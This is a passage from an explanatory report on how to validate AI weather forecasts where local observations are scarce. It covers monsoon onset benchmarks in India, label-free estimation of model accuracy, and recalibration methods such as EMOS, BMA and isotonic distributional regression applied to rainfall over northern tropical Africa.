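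In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested how well six AI models and ECMWF's physical model forecast the monsoon's onset. They checked the forecasts against IMD's daily rainfall record from a fixed network of 1,380 gauges. They defined the onset as the start of the first five-day wet spell after 2 June that brought as much rain as a typical wet spell in that place. The monsoon usually reaches Kerala, in the far south, around 2 June, and ignoring earlier rain removed about 74% of false starts. They ran forecasts twice a week from early May, whether or not an onset was near, so the models had plenty of chances to raise false alarms.

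The monsoon starts only once a year, and most of the models had trained on data up to about 2018, which left six years for a fair test. India's gauge record goes back to 1901, so Masiwal and colleagues could also test the models on 1965 to 1978, which comes before most of the training data. Forecasts for those years start from less accurate estimates of the weather conditions because satellite data were not yet available.

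In the recent years, most models predicted the onset of the rains about two days more accurately than the historical average date, for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Beyond that, most were no better than the average date. All the models that gave probabilities were overconfident; the rains arrived less often than most of those probabilities implied.

Masiwal and colleagues also defined onset using large-scale winds from ERA5. By this measure the models looked better, beating the baseline by three to four days at lead times of up to 15 days, and most still had skill beyond that. Large-scale winds are easier to predict than local rain, but Masiwal and colleagues suggest the models' training on ERA5 winds may also have helped.

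The local tests affected which models the farmers' forecasts used. GraphCast had strong global scores but lacked skill several weeks ahead. FuXi sometimes predicted no onset during a summer. The programme chose AIFS and NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with a neural network.

Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, argue that a forecast should improve on what farmers already know, including whether the rains have started. Even these two AI models did not do so on their own more than a week ahead. The researchers therefore combined the two models' rainfall forecasts with probabilities based on 124 years of gauge records, using a regression that also reduced the models' overconfidence. They tested the combined forecast on each year from 2000 to 2024 after fitting it to the other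 years. For forecasts up to four weeks ahead, its Brier score was 5% to 10% better than climatology's.

The 2025 season was a hard test because the monsoon reached the Indian mainland eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks. The combined forecast's Brier score was about 20% better than climatology's, mainly because climatology did badly in such an unusual year. Individually, the two AI models did well up to 15 days ahead, with average errors in the onset date of 2.3 days for AIFS and 2.5 for NeuralGCM, compared with 6 for climatology. From 16 to 30 days ahead, NeuralGCM's average error was 4.9 days, but AIFS's was 6.8, which was worse than climatology's.

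The researchers chose these areas partly on how well the AI models had done there before, so they had reason to expect good scores. The scores also leave out seven grid cells, each two degrees wide, where the rains met the onset definition before any forecast went out. Aitken and colleagues excluded these cases because they provide little information about the model, but the farmers there got no useful warning.

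This programme is good evidence for testing locally first. Without the gauge records, the ministry could have sent out overconfident probabilities that, at longer range, were less accurate than what farmers already knew. The programme also partly answers the objection that local proof takes years to gather. Where a country has an archive, an AI model can quickly produce forecasts for decades of past weather to compare with it. IMD has since launched its own AI monsoon model (Mukherjee, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, 2026) and could check it against the same gauges. Chad has no comparable record, so the objection still has force there.

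### One gauge and a whole grid cell

A station measures the weather at one point, while a model forecasts an average over a grid cell. In many AI models, each cell is a quarter of a degree wide, or about 28 km at the equator. Some of the error in any station test comes from this mismatch, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

For temperature, the main problem is the difference in height between a station and the model's grid cell. Air typically cools by about 6.5°C per kilometre, so a station 300 metres below the average height of its cell will be about 2°C warmer than a perfect forecast for the cell. Forecasting centres face the same problem when they use station data. In Tajikistan, ECMWF uses pressure and temperature readings from only about 17% of a set of new low-cost stations in its main atmospheric analysis. One reason for excluding a station is that this height difference is too large.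 An excluded station's readings may still be accurate, and they could be useful for checking forecasts because the analysis has not used them.

Rain varies even more within a cell. Suppose a storm drops 50 mm on one of five gauges in a cell and misses the other four. The average is 10 mm, so a forecast of 10 mm is perfect for the cell. Compared with the individual gauges, the same forecast misses heavy rain at one and predicts rain at four that stayed dry. Gupta and colleagues found the same errors in India, too much light rain and too little heavy rain. They used gauge data averaged onto a grid, which reduces the mismatch, but where a cell contains only one or two gauges, the average still behaves much like a single-point measurement. The remaining mismatch could explain some of the missing heavy rain in their results.

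A similar mismatch occurs in time. AIFS gives a forecast every six hours, and during a heatwave in Delhi in May 2022 it missed the afternoon peak and put the maximum temperature 5°C too low.

The objection is a good one if the purpose is to judge how well a model represents the atmosphere. It is weaker if the purpose is to decide whether people can rely on the forecast, because a farmer's field is much closer in size to a rain gauge than to a grid cell. If showers usually wet half of a cell, a well-calibrated 70% chance of rain somewhere in the cell means only about a 35% chance at a given field. Local gauges can reveal that difference, which the farmer needs to know.

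Researchers can reduce the mismatch by adjusting temperatures for height or by averaging many gauges. Masiwal and colleagues averaged rainfall over squares about 400 km wide. This made the comparison fairer, but the rains can start on quite different dates within a square that size. Partly for this reason, the programme avoided areas where onset dates varied widely within a square.

### Places without stations

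Local stations may also not represent the area around them. Africa covers about 30 million square kilometres, so a test with 100 stations has one for every 300,000 square kilometres, an area about the size of Italy. MAUSAM's 458 stations in India amount to one for every 7,000 square kilometres, a network about 40 times as dense. The African stations are also unevenly spread. Ligawa and Kaburia, in *Weather Monitoring*, describe significant gaps in the Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory's network. Even RealBench's 11,539 stations are sparse in deserts and parts of Africa.

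If most of a country's stations are at airports and in towns, a model could pass a local test and still fail in the highlands between them. Supporters of global testing can fairly say that a local test also relies on one place resembling another, but the distances are usually shorter. ERA5 has a value for every grid cell, but far from any station that value depends heavily on a physical model, so using ERA5 does not avoid the problem.

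Because stations cluster around towns and airports, a good local result is less informative than a bad one. If events given a 70% chance happen only 40% of the time at a country's main stations, and the difference between point observations and grid-cell forecasts cannot explain the gap, the weather service has enough reason not to publish the probabilities uncorrected. If the forecast and observed frequencies match, the service has evidence for the towns and airports but much less for everywhere else. On Lake Victoria, for example, storms and high waves capsize boats and kill thousands of people a year, and the region has historically had too few stations to give a clear picture of its weather, according to Eos. Good results at airports on the shore would give a fishing crew little reason to trust a forecast of a 5% chance of a storm on open water.

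## The case for estimating performance without local outcomes

Chad has few rain gauges, but satellites observe its clouds every day, and global weather analyses estimate the temperature, wind and humidity above it. Many other places where nobody records outcomes also have plenty of data on a model's inputs. Machine-learning researchers call such data unlabelled, and some argue that it can reveal a lot about how well a model works in a new region. They estimate the model's error rate or calibration there using the model itself, inputs and outcomes from its home region, and only inputs from the new one.

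The main advantage of these methods is speed, since a government could have an estimate within days instead of years. But without local outcomes, it has to make an assumption about how the two regions differ. Most tests of these methods use classifiers, which sort cases into categories such as types of land use, so the results apply only loosely to rain forecasts.

### Reweighting the results from home

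The simplest method, importance weighting, recalculates the home results as if the home region had the new region's mix of inputs. Suppose a model forecasts whether it will rain, and there are only two kinds of input, clear mornings and cloudy ones. At home, 80% of mornings are clear, and the model is wrong on 5% of them. The other 20% are cloudy, and it is wrong on 30% of those. Its home error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%.

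In the new region, satellite images show that only 40% of mornings are clear and 60% are cloudy. Each clear morning in the home record therefore gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each cloudy one a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. In general:

estimated error = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) × errorᵢ

w(x) = frequency of input x in the new region ÷ its frequency at home

errorᵢ is 1 if forecast i was wrong and 0 if it was right. In a home record of 1,000 days, the model made 40 errors on clear mornings and 60 on cloudy ones. With weights of 0.5 for clear mornings and 3 for cloudy ones, the estimate is (40 × 0.5 + 60 × 3)/1,000 = 20%, twice the error rate at home. Replacing errorᵢ with the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome gives an estimate of the Brier score.

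The estimate is right if the new region differs from home only in how often each kind of input occurs, so that cloudy mornings there bring rain as often as cloudy mornings at home. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Every kind of input in the new region must also occur at home, preferably often. If 60% of mornings in the new region were cloudy but only 10 of 1,000 were at home, each of those ten would get a weight of 60, and one more error among them would raise the estimated error rate by six percentage points.

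Real models have far more than two kinds of input, so developers can't find the weights by counting inputs of each kind. They instead train a second model to estimate the probability that an input comes from the new region. If the two regions supply equal numbers of inputs and this probability is 75% for a given input, that input's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

### Using the model's own confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence, a method that needs no weights. Suppose a classifier gets 20% of its home images wrong. The developer finds the confidence threshold that 20% of all the home images fall below, say 65%. If 35% of images from the new region fall below the same threshold, the estimated error rate there is 35%.

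The method works as long as the share of images below the threshold still equals the model's error rate in the new region, even if those images are not the ones the model gets wrong. This requires the model's confidence to fall at the same pace as its accuracy.

Garg and colleagues tested this method on many sets of images and texts, using the true outcomes only to check the estimates. For satellite images from FMoW-WILDS, a dataset covering many regions and years, the estimated accuracy was off by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.8 points when the model's average confidence was used as the estimate. The method did worse when the new data contained types of things absent from the training data, such as new species of bear for a model trained to recognise bears from other species. On four such test sets, the estimates were off by 7 to 18 points. A country whose crops or houses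 look unlike any in the training data is probably closer to this case.

A broader comparison also found that these methods often fail when data change in realistic ways. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on 29 datasets. It measured how well each method ranked a group of models by their true accuracy on new data, and counted a rank correlation above 0.7 as a success. Nine methods succeeded on a set of artificially corrupted images, but only two, including average thresholded confidence, succeeded on a set with images in six different styles.

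One exception was a dataset in which the backgrounds of the images changed. Nine methods succeeded on it even though the changes were complex. Yu and colleagues suggest that new backgrounds mostly alter the inputs and leave their relation to the outcome intact. The methods may therefore cope with large changes in the inputs as long as that relation holds.

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) combines weighting with confidence for models that make yes-or-no predictions. The method first estimates the weights with a second model, as above. It then uses the weighted home outcomes to recalibrate the original model's probabilities, so that home cases resembling the new region count for more. Finally, it applies the recalibrated probabilities to the new region's inputs and calculates the expected number of mistakes. A "yes"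 with a recalibrated probability of 90% has a 90% chance of being right, and a "no" with a probability of 20% has an 80% chance. The average of these chances is the estimated accuracy. The same probabilities give the expected numbers of misses and false alarms, which are used to estimate the F1 score.

To test the method, Białek and colleagues trained models on 2015 census data from the 50 US states to predict, for example, income and employment. They used outcomes from 2016 as the home record and estimated performance in 2017 and 2018 in batches of 2,000 people. They measured how far off each estimate was in standard errors, the amount by which a score typically varies by chance between batches. Their estimates of accuracy were off by 0.97 standard errors on average, compared with 1.04 for importance weighting, 1.58 for average thresholded confidence and 1.62 for assuming that nothing had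 changed. Chance alone would produce an error of about 0.8, so there was little room to do better.

However, each of these tests stayed within one state, so they show that the method can track changes over a year or two, not that it can handle differences as large as those between Germany and Chad. The method also works best with few input variables, whereas a global weather model takes in millions of values. Białek and colleagues prove that, for measures such as accuracy, the estimate's error is no larger than the average calibration error of the recalibrated probabilities in the new region. But a weather service without local records cannot measure that calibration error, so it cannot use this result to bound the estimate's error.

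### When the outcome is rarer or more common

These methods fail if the outcome becomes more or less common for reasons that the inputs do not capture. The model described earlier, which outputs either 70% or 30%, needed correcting when it moved from a region where it rains on half of all days to a drier one. The correction depends on how often it rains in the drier region, which a developer can sometimes work out from the model's outputs without any rain records.

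In its home region, this model outputs 70% before 70% of wet days and before 30% of dry days. Suppose the same holds in the new region, where an unknown share r of days are wet. The model will then output 70% on a share of days equal to 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r). If the developer sees an output of 70% on 38% of days, r must be (0.38 − 0.30)/0.40 = 0.20. The developer can then correct the outputs to 37% and 10%, as before, without measuring rainfall there.

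*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) simulates a similar change, in which two equally common outcomes shift to frequencies of 20% and 80%. Correcting for the shift with estimated frequencies gave nearly perfect calibration, almost identical to the result with the true frequencies.

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, in *LaSCal*, extend the idea to models with many categories and use it to estimate the calibration error itself. For each stated probability z, they estimate how often the outcome follows in the new region:

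frequency after z = ω × (share of home cases with output z and the outcome) ÷ (share of new cases with output z)

ω is the outcome's frequency in the new region divided by its frequency in the home region. In the rain example, ω is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and 35% of home days had both an output of 70% and rain, so the estimated frequency of rain on days with that output in the new region is 0.4 × 0.35/0.38 = 37%. The gap between 70% and 37% is the estimated miscalibration for that output. LaSCal then looks for the temperature that minimizes the average gap. The temperature is a single number that makes all of the model's probabilities more or less extreme.

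In one test, models predicted star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews. LaSCal cut the average calibration error from 19.2 to 3.4, on a scale that adds up the error over all categories and multiplies it by 100. Ordinary recalibration with home data cut it to 6.1. On photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras, LaSCal cut the error only from 19.4 to 14.7. The researchers created both shifts by deleting examples from some categories, so the method's assumption held by design. They also tested photographs from cameras in places missing from the training data, where the inputs changed too, and LaSCal still beat recalibration with home data.

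The method needs around 4,000 inputs, according to Popordanoska and colleagues, who found that with fewer it tends to overstate the calibration error, which is safer than understating it. At one forecast a day, a single town would take about 11 years to supply that many. A whole country could supply them within days, but neighbouring towns share the same weather, so their forecasts would add much less information than the same number of independent ones.

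LaSCal relies on the assumption that each outcome comes with the same evidence in both regions. This is more plausible for a disease outbreak, in which more people fall ill but the illness causes the same symptoms, than for rain. The humidity that comes with rain differs even within northern tropical Africa.

### Distances between regions

Another approach is to measure how different two regions look and use that difference to predict how much accuracy a model will lose when it moves between them. *Predicting Out-of-Domain Performance Under Geographic Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Klemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with satellite images of 62 types of building and land use. A pretrained network turned each image into a list of numbers, and the researchers defined the distance between two continents as the least total change needed to turn one continent's lists into the other's. They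 trained a model on each of five continents, tested it on the other four, and compared the loss of accuracy with the distance.

Larger distances tended to go with larger losses, but the p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.27, so the pattern could easily be due to chance. The number of kilometres between images was no use for predicting losses. Differences in the amount of training data also made the comparison harder to interpret, because the models that did worst elsewhere came from Oceania, which had about 4,000 training images, compared with 55,000 for the Americas.

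*OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the same group and a new co-author, compared countries instead of continents and found clearer results. The table gives the rank correlation between the distance and the loss of accuracy, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs of countries in the same order.

| Distance based on | Flickr photos (62 countries) | Satellite images (25 countries) | Photos of everyday objects (19 countries) |
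|---|---|---|---|
| Image content | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Coordinates, through a location model | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Kilometres | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The location model is a network trained on photos with known locations to learn what different places look like. It needs only latitude and longitude as input, so a developer could use it before collecting any images from the new country. Zhang and colleagues use such distances to map where a model should transfer well. For a model trained in the United States, the map predicts better transfer to Canada and Australia.

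These distances are more useful for choosing between models or training data than for validating a model. Even the best distance for satellite images explained only about 41% of the variation in lost accuracy. Estimating the loss from a distance also requires outcomes from other countries, to show how much accuracy models usually lose at that distance. The satellite test used only countries with abundant data, so it is uncertain whether the same relation holds for Chad. These results also cover only accuracy, and a model could lose little accuracy in a new country but still become badly overconfident.

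### Two regions with the same inputs

These methods will always need an assumption, however much they are refined. Suppose that in regions A and B, the air a few kilometres up is moist on half of all mornings and dry on the rest, and that this is the model's only input. In region A, as in the region where the model was calibrated, it rains on 80% of the moist days and 20% of the dry ones. In region B, it rains on 20% of the moist days and 80% of the dry ones. The model gives an 80% chance of rain on moist days and 20% on dry days in both regions.

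In region A, the model is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16. In region B, it scores 0.52, which is worse than climatology's 0.25 by a factor of about two. But the inputs are identical in both regions, so the model's outputs, its confidence, the importance weights and the distance from the calibration data are identical too. Any method that uses only this information must give both regions the same estimate, which must be wrong for at least one of them. Even a count of wet days would not help, because it rains on half of all days in both regions.

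Garg and colleagues prove that nobody can determine an arbitrary model's accuracy in a new region without an assumption that fixes how outcomes depend on inputs there. This holds even with unlimited data on inputs and outcomes from the calibration region and unlimited inputs from the new one. No single method therefore works for every kind of shift.

The assumptions used in practice can also contradict each other. The developer who saw an output of 70% on 38% of mornings, instead of half of them, concluded that rain was rarer. But perhaps the new region simply has fewer mornings of the kind that lead to that output, and such mornings bring rain as often as they do at home. Both explanations fit everything the developer can see:

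| | Only the frequency of rain changed | Only the mix of inputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| Days with an output of 70% | 38% | 38% |
| Days with rain | 20% | 45% |
| Rain after an output of 70% | 37% | 70% |
| Rain after an output of 30% | 10% | 30% |

If the first explanation is right, the model badly overstates the chance of rain and needs correcting, but if the second is right, the model is already perfectly calibrated and the correction would make it miscalibrated.

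Supporters of these methods might object that real regions are rarely as alike as A and B. The more information a model has about each case, the more reasonable it is to assume that similar inputs lead to similar outcomes. In northern tropical Africa, for example, a model can use the total moisture in the air to identify which humidity pattern applies, but only if the data from its home region include both patterns.

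### How calibration holds up in practice

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) measured how calibration changes when the data change. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as wildlife cameras in new locations and hospitals with different scanners and patients. Models that started from large pretrained networks stayed better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging the predictions of several models also improved calibration.

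The most surprising finding was that adding photographs of textures, such as fabric or bark, to the home data used for recalibration improved single models' calibration under shift, even for medical scans. The pictures presumably make the recalibrated model less confident about unusual inputs. Simple recalibration with these pictures did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data. But when the researchers averaged several models, the pictures often made calibration worse.

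Methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it in the setting where the model was developed. A developer who chooses a recalibration method by its scores in that setting may therefore choose the wrong one for use elsewhere. Roschewitz and colleagues identify methods that tend to help, but a user in a new country still would not know how large the remaining error is there.

Models for satellite imagery have had less scrutiny. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 papers on general-purpose models for such images and found that none reported a measure of calibration. It then tested 16 pretrained networks, some trained on satellite or aerial images and others on ordinary photographs, on images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and blur added.

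With moderately heavy cloud, the third of five levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and almost all of the models became overconfident. The models' calibration rankings on clear and cloudy images were almost uncorrelated (0.07). Recalibrating with clear images did not help. For the models trained on satellite or aerial images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.400 before recalibration and 0.403 after.

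Methods that infer accuracy from confidence will probably overestimate the performance of a model that stays confident while its accuracy collapses. Such overconfidence also undermines the common precaution of acting only on a model's most confident predictions. Under severe corruption, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions barely improved accuracy.

The shifts were simulated, and moving to a new country changes much more than cloud cover. Lehmann and colleagues cite a separate benchmark, EarthShift, that tests eight satellite-image models on real changes of place, sensor and date. The models' performance fell by roughly 15% to 20%, much less than under heavy simulated cloud, but EarthShift does not measure calibration.

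### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Unlabelled data can support the more modest conclusion that a model is being used on inputs unlike its training data. Some detectors measure how far a new input is from the nearest training examples and flag it if the distance is unusually large. Others examine activity inside the network. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that such signals are more promising than the model's confidence, and mention TARDIS, a detector of this type that its developers tested on 17 changes in satellite data.

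Using a detector to flag unfamiliar conditions is easier to defend than using it to estimate error, because flagging requires only the inputs. A detector would probably have flagged the high-altitude conditions in the Andes and Himalayas where WeatherNext 3's temperature forecasts were biased. A weather service could then withhold the probabilities for those areas, or put its next few stations there, without knowing how large the errors were.

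However, Białek and colleagues note that changes in inputs often have little effect on a model's performance, so a service that withheld every flagged forecast would lose some good ones. The absence of a flag is even less informative, since every input in region B is familiar and yet the forecasts there are worse than useless. A detector can therefore give a weather service reasons to distrust a model in some places, but it cannot show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

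### Checking the assumption with a few outcomes

Defenders of label-free estimates can reply that a few local outcomes are often enough to test the assumption, even when they are too few to measure the model's performance directly. In the example with two explanations, it rains on either 37% or 70% of the days when the model's output is 70%. Over 30 such days, the developer would expect about 11 wet days under the first explanation and 21 under the second. Because wet days come in runs, the 30 days should be spread over a season or more, and chance would then rarely hide a difference that large. One volunteer with a rain gauge could collect the data. The developer could then use thousands of unlabelled inputs to estimate how the model performs across the region. Other methods combine a few outcomes with many predictions.

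Defenders of this approach can also point out that global and local tests rest on assumptions too, and that the assumption behind importance weighting is at least stated precisely enough to check.

This argument is good for common events such as ordinary rain, but it is easier to reject an assumption with a few outcomes than to confirm one. If 16 of the 30 days were wet, neither explanation would fit well, and the developer would be left without an estimate. If 21 were wet, the inputs-only explanation would have passed at one gauge in one season, but the relation between inputs and rain could still differ a few hundred kilometres away. Rare events are even harder to check, because recording 30 five-year floods on one river would take about 150 years. Pooling many rivers would be faster, but it would again require assuming that one river behaves like another.

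## The case for recalibrating first and judging afterwards

A weather service can use a few local outcomes to correct the model's probabilities as well as to test an assumption. Some forecasters think it should make this correction first and then judge the model on the corrected probabilities. They expect raw output to be miscalibrated in a new region, but many of the errors recur day after day, so a simple statistical correction can remove much of the error. Unlike a thermometer that gives random readings, one that always reads 3°C too high is still useful to anyone who knows about the error.

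The order of recalibration and judging can change which model a service chooses. The rain forecast in the earlier example had a skill of −0.2 before recalibration and +0.1 after it. A competing forecast with a skill of +0.05 both before and after would look much better if the service judged the raw forecasts, although it contains less information about the weather.

Recalibration needs data on local outcomes, so this view offers little to a country that has no such data. Where the data exist, the view's supporters would use them to improve the model's probabilities before anyone decides whether to publish those probabilities.

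### Learning from past errors

Forecasters have corrected models in this way for about half a century. In the early 1970s, meteorologists at the US National Weather Service introduced model output statistics, which uses past forecasts and observations at a station to fit an equation such as:

observed temperature ≈ a + b × forecast temperature

For the station described earlier, 300 metres below the average height of its grid cell, the fit would give about 2 for a and about 1 for b, even if the station's height is not an input.

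Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) applies the same idea to a whole ensemble. It replaces the separate members with one smooth probability distribution. Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues (2018), in *Skill of Global Raw and Postprocessed Ensemble Predictions of Rainfall over Northern Tropical Africa*, used a version for rain. For the ECMWF ensemble, which has a high-resolution run, a control run and 50 other members, the distribution's position and width are:

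position = a₀ + a₁ × high-resolution run + a₂ × control run + a₃ × mean of the other members + a₄ × share of members with no rain

width = b₀ + b₁ × average difference between members

Any probability below zero millimetres counts as the chance of a dry day. The coefficients are those that give the lowest CRPS over a recent training period. If the ensemble members have usually been too close together, the fitted distribution is wider than the ensemble, which reduces the overconfidence.

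Bayesian model averaging (BMA) keeps the members separate. It gives each one its own distribution, made up of a chance of no rain and a curve for the possible amounts, and then takes a weighted sum:

p(y) = w₁g₁(y) + w₂g₂(y) + … + wₘgₘ(y)

Here gᵢ is the distribution around member i, and the weights add up to 1. A member that did well in the training period gets a larger weight, but the 50 ordinary ECMWF members all have the same weight.

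A forecast for Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, shows the effect of both methods. Of the 52 ECMWF members, 11 predicted more than 200 mm of rain over five days in August 2007, and the control run predicted nearly 500 mm. Counting members gives a 21% chance of more than 200 mm. EMOS gave a 90% chance of less than 174 mm, and BMA gave a 90% chance of less than 141 mm, so both reduced the chance of more than 200 mm to below 10%. The actual rainfall was well within the range that both methods gave as likely.

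### A method with one assumption

EMOS and BMA require a statistician to choose the shape of the distributions. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2019) proposed a method, IDR, that avoids this choice. IDR assumes only that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of exceeding any given amount.

The table shows a fit to six invented days, sorted by how much rain the model forecast.

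| Model forecast (mm) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain that fell (mm) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 15 | 6 | 30 |
| Fitted chance of more than 1 mm | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fitted chance of more than 10 mm | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

More than 1 mm fell after the forecast of 3 mm but not after the forecast of 5 mm, which is the wrong way round. IDR therefore pools those two days and gives each a 50% chance. For the 10 mm threshold, it pools the days with forecasts of 8 mm and 12 mm. With the days numbered in order of the forecast, the general rule is:

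chance for day i = max over k ≤ i of [ min over j ≥ k of (share of days k to j on which the event happened) ]

For the third day and the 1 mm threshold, the smallest share is 0 starting from the first day, 1/2 starting from the second and 0 starting from the third, so the largest is 1/2. Repeating this for every threshold gives a complete distribution. After a forecast of 8 mm, for example, the fit gives equal chances to 6 mm and 15 mm.

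Henzi and colleagues prove that no other set of distributions that respects the ordering has a lower CRPS than IDR's on the data used for the fit, and that the same holds for a broad class of other proper scores. In a test on ECMWF rainfall forecasts, IDR was competitive with versions of EMOS and BMA developed specifically for rain. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) applies IDR to models that output a single number, such as 8 mm, and needs only an archive of past forecasts and outcomes. The method can therefore derive probabilities from an AI model's single-number forecasts.

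### Recalibrating a classifier

Many classifiers already output a probability. A common way to correct it is logistic recalibration:

logit p′ = a + b · logit p

Here p is the model's probability, p′ is the corrected one, and logit p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The developer fits a and b to local outcomes. Changing a raises or lowers all the probabilities, while a value of b below 1 makes them less extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, an output of 90% becomes 75% and an output of 10% becomes 25%.

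The earlier correction for a drier region is the special case where b = 1 and a = ln 0.25 = −1.39, which changes outputs of 70% and 30% to 37% and 10%. When there are two categories, adjusting only the temperature, as LaSCal does, means fixing a at 0. This can correct overconfidence but not a change in how often it rains.

As long as b is positive, logistic recalibration keeps the cases in the same order, so it does not change how well the model ranks them. In region B of the earlier example, where moist air brought dry days, the fit would give b = −1. This would turn a forecast of 80% into 20% and lower the Brier score from 0.52 to 0.16. IDR does not allow such a reversal, so it would pool all the days at 50% and score 0.25, the same as climatology. But a negative b should worry a forecaster, because it means that the model has the relationship backwards, and the reversal may not hold in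 the next district.

### Nine ensembles over northern tropical Africa

Vogel and colleagues used EMOS and BMA to test how useful global rainfall forecasts could be for northern tropical Africa once their recurring errors were removed. They took ensembles from nine forecasting centres for the monsoon seasons of 2007 to 2014, and observations from a database of 960 stations that researchers in Karlsruhe had built with African weather services. In the study area, 132 gauges had records complete enough to use and supplied about 21,000 daily readings a season.

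The researchers divided the gauges into three regions and fitted each correction to the previous 20 days of data, pooled from all the gauges in a region. The West Sahel had about 35 gauges, so each fit there used roughly 700 pairs of forecasts and readings. Training periods of up to 50 days gave similar results. The climatology used readings from the same place in the previous 30 years, within two days of the same calendar date.

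The table gives the Brier scores for whether a day had more than 0.2 mm of rain, using ECMWF's forecasts for the coming day.

| | West Sahel | East Sahel | Guinea Coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Climatology | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| After EMOS | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| After BMA | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The raw ensemble did worse than climatology in every region and every season. On the Guinea Coast, its score was nearly twice the 0.25 that a constant forecast of a 50% chance of rain would get. The ensemble was much too wet, and about 56% of the gauge readings there were lower than all 52 members' forecasts.

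Recalibration removed most of this error. In the West Sahel, BMA raised the skill from −0.68 to about +0.05. The Brier score fell from 0.32 to 0.18, which suggests that miscalibration accounted for about 0.14 of the raw forecast's score. The recalibrated forecast beat climatology by only about 0.01, so the ensemble contained hardly any information about the next day's rain beyond what the place and date already gave.

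Other results also suggest that the ensemble lacked information. The recalibrated chance of rain hardly ever exceeded 70%. Recalibration barely changed the ensemble's ability to tell wet days from dry ones in either part of the Sahel, and that ability was only slightly better than climatology's. The members often all missed a storm, or nearly all predicted rain that never came. Vogel and colleagues suspect the main cause was the models' simplified treatment of thunderstorms. Lines of organised storms bring most of the Sahel's rain, and global models could not represent them properly.

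The researchers also tried easier tasks, such as forecasting rainfall over five days or over larger areas. For boxes five degrees wide and two degrees high in the West Sahel, BMA's CRPS was 6% better than climatology's, measured against satellite estimates. Combining seven centres' ensembles gave better forecasts than any one of them, but again the gain was small. The results were similar for all nine ensembles, so choosing a different centre would not have solved the problem.

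Recalibration worked better elsewhere in the tropics. Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues (2020), in *Skill of Global Raw and Postprocessed Ensemble Predictions of Rainfall in the Tropics*, compared the ECMWF and Canadian ensembles with satellite rainfall between 30 degrees south and 30 degrees north. The raw forecasts of whether it would rain beat climatology at only about half of all land points. Recalibration with EMOS raised that share to 87% for ECMWF and 82% for the Canadian ensemble. For rainfall amounts, the share rose from about 60% to 97% and 88% respectively. But over tropical Africa, even recalibrated forecasts were hardly better than climatology. The poor results of 2018 therefore seem to reflect the models' difficulty with African rain more than a weakness of recalibration.

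### Better information

If the ensembles lacked information about African rain, a model with more of that information should do better after the same kind of correction. Walz and colleagues found this in northern tropical Africa. They trained a neural network to predict the next day's rain from inputs that included rainfall maps for the previous three days, then used EasyUQ to turn its single prediction into probabilities. For the July to September seasons of 2011 to 2019, the resulting forecasts at the best locations were up to 40% better than climatology at predicting whether it would rain and up to 30% better at predicting the amount, based on satellite rainfall estimates.

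Recalibrated ECMWF forecasts were about as well calibrated as the network's, but the network was much better at telling wet days from dry ones. Its advantage came mainly from better information, the kind of difference that recalibrating first should reveal. Walz and colleagues also found that ECMWF's single high-resolution run did better after EasyUQ than the recalibrated 51-run ensemble, so a service that judged the ensemble by its size would have overrated it.

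Recalibration did not help everywhere. It made the ensemble's rain probabilities worse around the highlands of Guinea and Sierra Leone and in the far west of Ethiopia. From Nigeria to South Sudan, the recalibrated forecasts mostly remained slightly worse than climatology. Walz and colleagues fitted each correction to earlier years and tested it on later ones, so improvement was not guaranteed. ECMWF also updated its model often during that period, and a correction fitted to an old version can be wrong for a new one. A service that recalibrates a model therefore needs to check the correction on later data.

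### AI and physical models after the same correction

Recalibrating first may also make comparisons between AI and physical models fairer. Benchmarks often score weather models by squared error, which may favour AI models because developers often train them to minimise it. Benchmarks also tend to use raw output from physical models, although weather services normally correct it before publishing a forecast. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies IDR to both kinds of model. It fits IDR to the same forecasts and outcomes that it uses for scoring, and calls the resulting score the potential CRPS.

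The potential CRPS depends on how a model orders the days, so a model that halves every rainfall amount gets the same score as one with the right amounts. In a simulation, Gneiting and colleagues made four sets of forecasts from the same information. One set predicted the average outcome, for example, and another gave a value that the outcome would exceed only 10% of the time. Their typical errors ranged from 7.6 to 12.5, but the potential CRPS was 3.52 for all four.

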